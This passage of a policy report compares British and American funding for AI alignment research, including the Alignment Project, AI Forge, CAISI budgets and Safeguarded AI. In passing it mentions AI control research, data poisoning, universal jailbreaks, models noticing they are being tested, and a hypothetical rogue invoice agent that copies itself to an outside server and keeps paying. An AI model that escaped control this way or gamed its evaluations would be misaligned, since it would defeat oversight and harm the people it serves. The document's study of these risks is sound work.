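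If all $40 million went to projects, it would pay for 26 at the first competition's ceiling of $1.5 million, or 13 at $3 million. Five awards of $1.5 million every six months would cost $15 million a year, so the money would last about two years and eight months. Five is a guess, since DARPA has promised only "several" awards.

### Progress by late 2026

NSF said the forum would open in summer 2026, and in practice it did, because it ran a competition. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described the first cycle as closed by 27 August. In late October, DARPA's web page still described the forum as something that AI Forge "will establish".

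Neither the agencies nor GovSignals had announced an award by late November. The forum's website listed no active projects at the end of August, as universities had registered only in June, and it still listed no winners three months later. The council may have chosen some winners whose contracts were not yet signed. The agencies and GovSignals have also not published how many universities submitted abstracts, how many reached Pitch Day or the date of that event. If the first projects begin around the turn of the year, their final demonstrations will take place at about the end of 2027.

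By 25 November GovSignals had posted a new version of the list of problems under the same title, with nine challenges instead of 15 and "AI Assurance" as a fourth thrust. Assurance includes two problems from the earlier list: checking science that is beyond human experts and justifying trust in a system as conditions change. Robustness has gone from five challenges to two, while control has three of the nine, the same one-third share as before.

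One of those three, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation", is new as a separate challenge. In June DARPA had mentioned the risk of an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" only when listing uses for sandboxes. The control thrust's lead question is now whether people can keep "effective authority over agents" as mission objectives change and automated AI capabilities grow. The revision therefore moves the programme a little further towards research on misalignment. Universities could not yet apply to work on any of it, since the website still gave 23 October, by then a month past, as the date for the next schedule.

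## What the two institutes can spend

CAISI helped choose the research problems for AI Forge but could not have paid for the work. Its entire budget for fiscal 2026 was about $15 million, less than half the $40 million planned for AI Forge. AISI has about six times as much money as CAISI and pays outside researchers itself.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Roughly £60 million to £67 million ($80 million to $90 million) before the October 2026 Budget | $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan |
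| Staff | Over 100 technical experts, plus other staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Parent department | Cabinet Office since July 2026, previously DSIT | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Legal basis | Government decision; no regulatory powers | Government decision; duties not set out in law |
| Grants for alignment research | Yes, including the Alignment Project | None announced |

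Two press comparisons with CAISI imply that AISI's budget is between £60 million and £67 million a year, at about $1.34 to the pound. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI "almost six times" CAISI's funding but counts CAISI's as $15 million, so AISI would have just under $90 million. The ratios differ mainly because the two articles use different figures for CAISI's budget.

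The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which probably employs a few dozen people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

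CAISI has a small staff, but Transformer reported that many people rate its technical talent among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models. The Associated Press has since reported staff departures.

### Is CAISI's budget $10 million or $15 million?

CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million from Congress, the same as in each of the two previous years. IFP's figure of $15 million also includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The fund lent CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP splits the loan evenly between the two years.

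The $10 million is a maximum. In the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the statement.

The loan covered only those two years. CAISI's budget will therefore drop by a third in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, unless Congress or the Commerce Department provides more money. The Associated Press was already using the lower figure in November.

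### Proposals for a larger budget

Lawmakers, the administration and outside experts all proposed larger budgets in 2026, but they disagreed about how much larger.

| Proposal | Annual amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | Think tank's estimate |
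| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress still negotiating appropriations in late November |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Think tank's estimate |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft, not introduced by mid-2026 |

Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write CAISI into law so that a future administration can't simply abolish it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved his bill on 25 June, and FedScoop describes the vote as unanimous. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate when the committee held a hearing on the science budget on 22 July.

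At that hearing Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios replied that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test advanced models earn much more in the private sector, and that he wanted CAISI to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Obernolte then said CAISI really needed "closer to $100 million a year", five times the sum in his own bill. To show the urgency, he cited the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed that week and which he called a "loss of control".

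Reports differ on why the bill offers so much less. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million during the committee's work on the bill, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. They said the rule blocked amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Both explanations may be partly true, since a sponsor has little reason to press an amendment that the rules forbid.

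The bill's $20 million would also be an authorisation, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The amount is $7 million less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing, about $11 million of the requested increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and any threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also fund 34 new posts in NIST's AI work, a large number for a centre as small as CAISI if most went there.

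In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave a slightly different total for CAISI's budget under the request, $28 million. They may have counted one item twice. The request raises NIST's AI funding by $17 million, made up of $16.053 million for CAISI and $0.947 million in adjustments to existing budgets. Adding both to CAISI's $10 million gives $27 million. Gates and Szakal added the full $17 million to $11 million, which seems to include the adjustments already.

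The administration proposed this increase for CAISI alongside cuts to most of the programs around it. Funding for NIST's laboratories would fall 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House version of the appropriations bill would give them slightly less, $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal.

Neither chamber's version had become law by late November. The House subcommittee's text, the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), dates from April. The Senate committee's draft, which has the same title, is dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* appeared beside a report that Congress had yet to agree on overall spending totals. Even an agreed total for NIST might not settle CAISI's share, because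 in 2026 Congress gave CAISI's share in the explanatory statement.

The Commerce Department could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress. IFP puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and estimates that the agency's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. They could double CAISI's $10 million by moving less than 1% of the account, though another part of NIST would lose the money. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them.

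### Could CAISI pay for outside alignment research?

The law probably doesn't stop CAISI from supporting outside research. Its parent agency, NIST, helped to pay for TRAILS, the university institute on trustworthy AI, and the account that funds CAISI also covers research grants and contracts. But none of the proposals for CAISI's budget would clearly give it a grant programme of its own.

The administration wants to spend the extra money on testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Obernolte's bill would let CAISI do much the same work as now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The Great American AI Act would give CAISI more money, but it would also move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. CAISI would need much of its larger budget to supervise those auditors.

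IFP's plan for an $84 million CAISI includes "contracting and grants", set at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads. That is about $7 million a year, roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. IFP included the money so that CAISI could pay for outside expertise, for example to help build a test for biological weapons risks. The 10% figure is an assumption in a cost estimate, and IFP does not propose a fund for alignment researchers.

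IFP also expects that CAISI, with $26 million, would be too small to collaborate with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness. CAISI has less than that now and is already a partner in AI Forge, so either IFP was too pessimistic or CAISI can spare very little staff time for the programme.

The EPIC Act, another bill before Congress, may offer the best route to something like the Alignment Project. It would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropies could support the agency's work. Like AISI's coalition, the foundation could raise private money for research. IFP envisions industry partnerships and fellowships to attract talent, so someone would still have to decide to spend the money on alignment. The foundation would also face the same questions about influence if AI companies donated to it.

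### Britain's October 2026 Budget

AISI already makes grants, so extra money could reach outside researchers without a new law. John Healey, the Chancellor, gave it an additional £120 million in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will support testing, research and the development of technical standards, but does not reserve any of it for alignment grants.

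The Treasury did not state the period for the £120 million either, although it gave one for some other items in the same announcement. The AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth, gets £23 million "over the next three years", and related work on jobs gets £10 million a year. If AISI spent the whole £120 million in one year, its budget would roughly triple, whereas over three years the money would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60% to 67%.

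AISI could easily afford another grant round from this money without contributions from OpenAI or anyone else. A quarter of it, £30 million, would exceed the total raised for the first round of the Alignment Project. But the government has also been giving AISI more to do. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered its expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that AI companies can call on it for independent evaluations. These tasks all require scarce experts who would otherwise do research or help select grants.

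Burnham's account of the risk would justify spending some of the money on alignment. He told a committee of MPs that AISI believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Testing can show how close that point is, but researchers also have to find better methods of control.

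The Budget also created a National Agentic Security Unit, which will receive £40 million to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to the trade publication Professional Security (2026). If an invoice agent copied itself to an outside server and kept making payments, the unit might trace the copies, help the bank block the payments and work out what had happened. Alignment researchers would study how training produced such an agent and how to train one that wouldn't do this. The unit's investigations could give them useful evidence, but its £40 million is for incident response and should not count as alignment funding.

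Most of the other money for AI security in the package is for defence against attackers or disease. The Treasury announced £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents. Another £60 million is for a government scheme that buys new technology, covering health and care as well as "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". A company might sell a tool for monitoring AI agents through this scheme, which is a poor fit for a university team studying why models become misaligned.

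### AISI's move to the Cabinet Office

AISI had changed departments three months before the Budget. Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that AISI and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. Mondaq's *UK Government Department DBT Renamed DBIST And Assumes Wider Responsibilities* (2026) reports that most of the changes took effect from 21 July where practicable.

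The move brings AISI closer to the Prime Minister. Narayan now attends cabinet, and a new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office directs the government's overall strategy. AISI was already well connected, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. In Transformer's assessment, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI has in Washington.

But Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* That risk is greater for AISI than for most public bodies, because its staff could earn far more at an AI company. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Industry estimates in the same article suggest the reorganisation could take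 up six months.

The change may also complicate the Alignment Project. DSIT used to oversee both AISI and UK Research and Innovation, two of the fund's public backers. Science policy has moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so another joint funding round may need two departments to agree.

The upheaval may also help explain why AISI had dropped its plan for a 2026 round by mid-August. If the reason was instead a lack of money, the October Budget has made that less likely to prevent a round in 2027.

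### Two institutes without legal powers

AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence, so Burnham could move it without an act of Parliament. It also can't order a company to hand over a model for testing, however large its budget. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and was the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally".

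CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and its position inside government has been much less secure. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

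By October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press found critics who fear political interference with CAISI's findings, and others who think being closer to the President could bring it more money.

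This kind of instability would harm a grant programme, because a university that hires a researcher for two years needs to know that the funding will last into the second year. Obernolte's bill would not create such a programme, but it would give CAISI a basis in law, which would make one easier to run.

### Why testing budgets should not count as alignment funding

Governments can learn from testing what an AI system can do or how it behaves under certain conditions. If a tester finds that a model can break into a bank's payment system, ministers can warn the banks and the developer can restrict access. Alignment research looks for ways to train a model that would never attempt the break-in on its own.

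CAISI, the US institute, mainly evaluates AI models. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed so that it could measure abilities relevant to national security. This is a sensible way to test whether a model could help someone attack a power station, but it reveals little about what the ordinary version would do unprompted, and even less about how to change its aims.

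A British example is AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarised two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. AISI's testers also tried to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. This took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. Both results are valuable, but the first measures capability and the second measures resistance to deliberate attack, so neither shows whether the model shares its developer's aims.

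The boundary is not always clear, because researchers need tests for deception, or for agents that exceed their instructions, to find out whether an alignment method works. The Alignment Project pays the ELLIS Institute to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A reasonable rule is to count the cost of inventing a better test for misalignment but not the cost of running established tests on each new model.

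Adding AISI's extra £120 million to the Alignment Project's £27 million grant fund would inflate the British total to £147 million, more than five times the size of the fund. Adding AISI's ordinary budget as well could count some money twice, because AISI is one of the fund's donors and may have paid its share from that budget. In the United States, adding CAISI's $15 million to the $40 million planned for AI Forge would inflate the total by more than a third.

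A count of public spending on alignment should include AISI's in-house alignment team and any similar work by CAISI's staff, but the published budget totals don't separate these costs from those of the testers.

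## The British and American programmes compared

Apart from testing, the two governments' main commitments are the Alignment Project and AI Forge, which are about the same size but differ in nearly every other way. The table converts pounds at $1.34, which is consistent with two published conversions. GovCon Exec converted the British fund's £27 million to more than $36.3 million, and *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) converted OpenAI's $7.5 million to about £5.6 million.

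| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 July 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| First awards | 20 February 2026, to 60 projects | None announced by late November 2026 |
| Total money | Over £27 million ($36 million) | $40 million (£30 million) planned; period unknown |
| Public share | Unknown; British public money is at most about £21 million ($28 million) | Unknown; DARPA expects companies to add models and computing |
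| Size of grant | Normally £50,000 to £1 million ($67,000 to $1.34 million) | $750,000 to $3 million "or higher"; at most $1.5 million in the first competition |
| Length of project | Six to 24 months | Up to 12 months |
| Who may apply | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | American universities and military academies; project leaders must be citizens or permanent residents |
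| Who chooses | A selection board, advised by expert reviewers; names unknown | A Governing Council; names unknown |
| Stated purpose | Reducing safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems | Breakthroughs in AI for national security |
| Subjects | Alignment and AI control, approached through fields from cryptography to cognitive science | Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness |

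The British and American programmes differ more in their purposes than in how they define their research. The AI Security Institute describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that "follows human intent" and stays under human oversight, and DARPA defines AI control in almost the same words. But DARPA says AI Forge is based on the hypothesis that research on its three subjects can get industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DARPA, NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said at the launch that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

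A sandbox that reliably holds a misaligned agent would serve the purposes of both the British fund and AI Forge. If a team showed that no existing sandbox can hold one, both programmes would gain important evidence about the risk, but AI Forge's sponsors would also have a reason to adopt AI more slowly.

AI Forge's projects are also larger and shorter than the British ones. The smallest project DARPA expects would receive $750,000 for one year, or $62,500 a month. The average British grant is at most about £450,000, which comes to roughly $25,000 a month over two years. An American team could hire several people at once and run bigger experiments, while a British grant could pay one postdoctoral researcher for long enough to follow up a surprising result. The GovSignals rules allow AI Forge teams to pay doctoral students, but 12 months covers only a fraction of a doctorate.

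### From policy to award

The White House recommended the American programme on 23 July 2025, and DARPA and NSF announced it a little over ten months later, in June 2026. Universities couldn't yet apply for money, because the June notice was a request for information, and DARPA stated in it that it was not a formal solicitation. The first competition followed that summer. An online grants listing for the DARPA programme gave the deadline for applications as 24 August 2026, 13 months after the White House's recommendation.

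Britain has no equivalent date, and the choice makes a big difference:

- From the founding document of November 2023, which allowed the institute to support outside research, to the opening of the fund took nearly 21 months.
- From Peter Kyle's Munich speech in February 2025 it took five and a half months.
- From the alignment team's plan of May 2025 it took 12 weeks.

Kyle's speech is probably the fairest comparison with the AI Action Plan, since one was a minister's statement about the problem and the other was the White House's. On that basis, the British took about half as long. The match is imperfect because Kyle didn't promise a fund, whereas the White House named the agency that should run the programme and the subjects it should cover. Measured from 2023, the British were slower.

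The second stage is easier to compare. AISI announced its awards nearly seven months after it opened the fund, and 163 days after applications closed. If AI Forge also takes 163 days from its August deadline, it will announce its first winners on about 3 February 2027, so the lack of awards in late November doesn't show that the Governing Council is slow. But the council's job is easier than AISI's was. Each university could submit one abstract, and 129 universities had registered by late August, so the council would have had at most about 130 abstracts to read, compared with more than 800 British applications.

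The first British grants came almost exactly a year after Kyle's speech, while the American programme had not yet announced any grants sixteen months after the AI Action Plan.

The British lead could disappear quite quickly. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect to repeat its programme in 2026, while DARPA plans to hold an AI Forge competition about every six months. If DARPA kept to that schedule, it would hold the third by late summer 2027.

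### Who spends more?

The comparison depends on what counts as alignment research. Neither country has published reliable annual figures, so the table compares whole programmes, using the same exchange rate.

| What counts | Britain | United States | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes with alignment or misalignment in their stated purpose | $36 million | Nothing | Britain |
| Programmes that name misalignment anywhere in their research agenda | $36 million | $40 million | United States |
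| As above, but only the four AI Forge challenges clearly about misalignment | $36 million | About $11 million | Britain |
| All identified programmes on interpretability, control and robustness | $115 million | At least $77 million | Britain, on an incomplete American count |
| As above, without Britain's Safeguarded AI | $36 million | At least $77 million | United States |

On the strictest definition, which requires a programme to include misalignment in its stated purpose, the United States has no programme. The UK AI Security Institute put "misaligned systems" in the stated purpose of its grant notice, whereas in AI Forge the word "misalignment" appears only in the details of the research agenda.

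Those details matter, however, because DARPA wants sandboxes partly to guard against misaligned agents. It would be odd to exclude a project on that problem because of the programme's title. Counting all of AI Forge puts the United States ahead by about $4 million, a lead that would disappear if the pound rose to $1.48. But that count also includes work on poisoned data and hostile hackers. The third row assumes that DARPA will divide the $40 million equally among its 15 challenges, which it hasn't said it will do.

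The third row is probably the best answer for anyone who cares mainly about misalignment, and it puts Britain well ahead.

The $36 million and $40 million are hard to compare for two further reasons. First, AISI has chosen its 60 projects, whereas the American sum is only a plan. (In the release that gives the $40 million figure, reproduced by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the Department of War also dedicates $200 million to remotely operated laboratories.) Second, much of the British fund is private money. If the American $40 million is all public, Washington has planned to spend at least $12 million more than the British government has put into the Alignment Project.

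### The £59 million programme that decides the wider count

Britain leads the wider count because of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the state agency that also contributes to the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million ($79 million), more than twice the Alignment Project's total.

Its teams are developing mathematical languages for describing a system and the rules it must obey. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to write the software that runs its pumps. The company's engineers first write a "world model", a mathematical description of the pumps and tanks, and a specification, such as a rule that no tank may overflow. The agent must then deliver the software with a proof certificate, an argument that the software meets the specification, which a simple program can check quickly.

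The company doesn't have to trust the agent, since a false proof would fail the check, but it does have to trust the world model. If the engineers forgot to include burst pipes in the model, the proof won't cover them.

This is a strong form of AI control that would work on an agent with any goals. But it needs a mathematical specification, which is easy to write for a rule like "no tank may overflow" but not for one like "don't deceive the accountants".

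ARIA's current aim also makes the programme harder to classify. The agency wants to use "fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems", which treats AI mainly as a tool for protecting infrastructure. In September 2026, the only funding open to new applicants was for cybersecurity. The project whose title comes closest to alignment, on learning-theoretic AI safety, is listed by ARIA as closed. An Oxford team is still working on the formal certification of AI agents, though.

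It is reasonable to include Safeguarded AI under control and robustness, but hard to justify calling the whole £59 million alignment funding.

The American figure of $77 million consists of AI Forge ($40 million), NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems ($20 million), the National Deep Inference Fabric ($9 million), Ziyu Yao's interpretability grant ($0.7 million) and a defence department award ($7.5 million). *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the defence award as a five-year project, led from Rutgers University, to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning so that AI systems are more reliable and can explain their conclusions. The award is easy to miss because it belongs to a general scheme for university research and would not appear on any list of AI safety programmes.

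There are almost certainly more such awards than those counted here. Another $38 million would put the United States level with Britain, and that is only about 5% of what NSF says it invests in AI each year. Counting TRAILS, the $20 million institute that works mostly on ethics and public participation, would close about half the gap. It is therefore uncertain which country leads on the wider definition.

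### Which subjects each side funds

AISI organised its agenda by academic field and DARPA organised its list by military need, so the two don't correspond exactly. The table covers all 15 challenges DARPA published in June 2026.

| AI Forge challenge | Closest match in the Alignment Project |
|---|---|
| Checking AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Scalable oversight and debate |
| Models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask a person | Learning theory; Ben Van Roy's study of how training produces misaligned systems |
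| Sandboxes for agents | AI control |
| Correcting agents while they work | AI control |
| Tests that predict how agents behave in use | Benchmark design; the ELLIS Institute's study of test awareness |
| The other four interpretability challenges | Eligible if they address misalignment, but not the main subject of any award described so far |
| Keeping a group of agents working after an attacker subverts some of them | Partly mechanism design |
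| Recording where every part of an AI system came from | Slightly LawZero's system for tracking the origin of web data |
| Poisoned training data; adaptive attackers; continual learning; measuring robustness | None |

Five of the 15 have a clear British counterpart, and four more could get British funding. On several of these, the two programmes approach the same problem from opposite directions. For example, Van Roy starts with a training process and asks how it could lead to a dangerously misaligned system. DARPA wants investigators to start with an agent that has misbehaved and trace the behaviour back to the part of its training that caused it, perhaps using behavioural "fingerprints" for common failures. If Van Roy's model is right, those investigators should be able to use it to decide which parts of training to examine.

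The robustness challenges, which concern deliberate attackers, are the main subject that only the United States funds. The British fund requires the risk to come from a misaligned system, so its purpose does not cover a fraudster who sends the invoice agent hidden instructions. It also does not cover an AI system that launches thousands of probing attacks a second, one of the threats DARPA describes. Only the American list covers agents that handle classified material.

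In British-funded experiments by Baines and colleagues, a few contrary training examples could change which motive a model followed. The researchers added those examples themselves, but an attacker could produce the same model by planting them, a technique known as data poisoning. The limits that DARPA wants on the influence of any one part of the data would therefore protect against careless developers as well as attackers.

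British public money is also available for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact, which the Alignment Project covers only in part. ARIA has joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and two other funders in a call for this research. The University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World* lists a maximum award of $1 million and a deadline of 8 August 2026. DARPA's version of the problem involves an attacker who takes over some of the agents, but the ARIA call also covers failures that need no attacker. For example, if thousands of companies' purchasing agents all react to the same rumour of a shortage, they can cause the shortage even though none of them has been hacked or is misaligned.

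Only Britain funds the more theoretical work, including the complexity theory behind debate, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's attempt to predict the outcome of training. It is also the only one to fund research on where human judgement goes wrong and LawZero's attempt to build a system without goals.

Most of this work addresses the second of the British fund's two questions, how to design systems that don't attempt harmful actions. DARPA seeks something similar in its challenge on models that defer to people. In most of its other 14 challenges, DARPA starts with a capable and possibly untrustworthy system and asks how to understand, contain, correct or defend it. If today's training methods routinely produce misaligned systems, DARPA's approach will be useful sooner. But it depends on containment still working as systems improve, and the British fund is paying for research that might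 make containment less necessary.

Being on DARPA's list also does not guarantee that a challenge will be funded. The Governing Council could choose five robustness projects and none on control, and universities may not have submitted abstracts for some of the challenges.

### British grants at American universities

The funder's country does not reliably indicate where the research happens. At least four of the Alignment Project's 60 awards went to teams at Stanford, Yale and MIT. If those four grants were of average size, they totalled between $1.5 million and $2.4 million. That is a small sum, but it was more than AI Forge had announced for any American university by late November.

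The UK government includes £5.6 million from OpenAI in the fund's total, so an American company may be paying for research at Stanford through a British government fund.

A professor in Edinburgh can't apply to AI Forge, and a British citizen working at Yale can lead a project only with permanent residence in the United States. Either could apply to AISI. Canada's approach falls between the two, since it joined the international fund but, as Brooks reported, reserved its own money for Canadian projects. Safeguarded AI has also included teams abroad, at the University of Pisa in Italy and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia.

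Researchers at Yale and MIT, which have both registered with AI Forge, could therefore seek money from both programmes. Bergemann and Morris's group could use a British grant to study incentives for AI agents, then enter an American competition with a proposal to protect groups of agents from manipulation, if an eligible member of the team led the proposal.

### Resolution's $160 million

One private donor has committed more to alignment than the two programmes combined. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research, announced a $160 million (£119 million) grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June and that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

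Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, is now Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist. The grant is at least seven times the funding gap he had asked donors to fill in the Alignment Project's first round.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Even the base is larger than the combined funding of the Alignment Project and AI Forge, about $76 million, and larger than AISI's annual budget before the October increase. Resolution has not said how many years the money has to last.

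Private money on this scale doesn't make the public programmes redundant, because most of it will stay inside one organisation. Resolution wants to give rigorous alignment research resources closer to those of the leading AI companies, which means paying for its own staff and computing. An economist at a Dutch university could get little of this money without going to work there. Resolution also plans a "small regranting budget" within the base, for good alignment research elsewhere and for shared infrastructure. It hasn't published the amount, but 10% of the base would be $10.8 million, or nearly a third of the Alignment Project's funding.

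Resolution also depends for now on a single donor, whereas the Alignment Project has fifteen members. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it has results.

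## Why the two governments took different routes

British and American officials have explained their own programmes more often than why the two differ, and their reasons overlap. When AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the work would protect the public from "the most serious risks AI could pose", according to the UK government. He also expected it to bring growth, better public services and skilled jobs. Transformer quoted the government as saying that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". By February 2026, encouraging adoption had become the main argument. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said people would have to trust AI before the country could get its full benefit, and the UK government gave faster medical scans as an example.

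American officials also wanted people to use AI more, which is why the White House recommended its research programme. Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence* reports that AI Forge seeks AI that is "understandable to its operators" and secure in "contested environments". British ministers talked mostly about patients and public services, while the Americans talked mostly about defence.

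This shared motive can't explain why the UK funded projects in eight countries while the US set up a competition for American universities. Six explanations are plausible. Officials have endorsed parts of some of them, and the rest is inference.

### Different mandates

AISI's mandate covered loss of control and CAISI's did not, which may explain the different routes. Kyle came close to giving this as the reason for the British fund when he described alignment as "at the heart of" what the institute had done "since day one". No American official seems to have said that CAISI's mandate kept it from funding alignment research, so the American half of the explanation is inferred.

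The mandate helped in Britain because AISI needed no new permission to support outside research. But the institute had held that permission for almost 21 months before it opened the fund. According to Transformer, Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, gave a more immediate reason at the launch, saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

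This explanation fits the United States less well. The Commerce Department had not included loss of control among the institute's tasks in 2023, so CAISI can't have dropped it from its mandate. The subject also remained in federal policy even though CAISI's mandate omitted it. Seven weeks after CAISI received that mandate, the White House recommended research on AI control with CAISI as a collaborator. In February 2023, before either institute existed, NSF had already invited proposals on systems that pursue unintended objectives.

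The agencies' mandates better explain who took charge. CAISI had orders to focus on "demonstrable risks", so a programme of basic research was a better fit for DARPA, a military agency.

### Who could give out the money

AISI could open a fund and choose the projects itself, whereas in the United States agencies other than CAISI held the money and the power to award it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes part of this argument in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, where it complains that CAISI has no basis in statute and too little money. The paper was about testing and forecasting, so applying its point to research grants is an inference.

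As this explanation would predict, the American programme started later, involved more agencies and reflected the priorities of whichever agency paid. CAISI would also have struggled to find people to run a fund like AISI's, for which AISI researchers screened more than 800 applications. The America First Policy Institute reports that federal salaries outside executive posts were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000.

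NSF has long experience awarding grants and uses outside experts to review applications, so it did not need a large alignment team. But it was short of staff for new work. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025.

Even so, the agencies had more freedom than this explanation suggests. NSF can start a small programme without a separate vote in Congress, and in 2023 it made its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards eight months after inviting proposals. Money was not especially scarce either. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts federal spending on AI research and development at about $3.3 billion a year. The whole $40 million planned for AI Forge is about 1.2% of that.

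The Atlantic Council also notes that this spending has been flat for four years, and that Congress has given NSF and NIST far less than it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Tight budgets give an agency reason to be careful about new commitments, but NSF still had to choose among them. In early 2026 Ellen Zegura, the acting head of its computer science directorate, was looking for ways to support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme on AI for science led by the Energy Department. If the White House had wanted NSF to fund alignment theory in 2025, NSF could probably have found a few million dollars for it.

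The division of money among agencies therefore explains the ten-month wait and DARPA's leading role fairly well, but not why none of the agencies with money chose the more theoretical subjects that AISI funds.

### "Safety" as a partisan word

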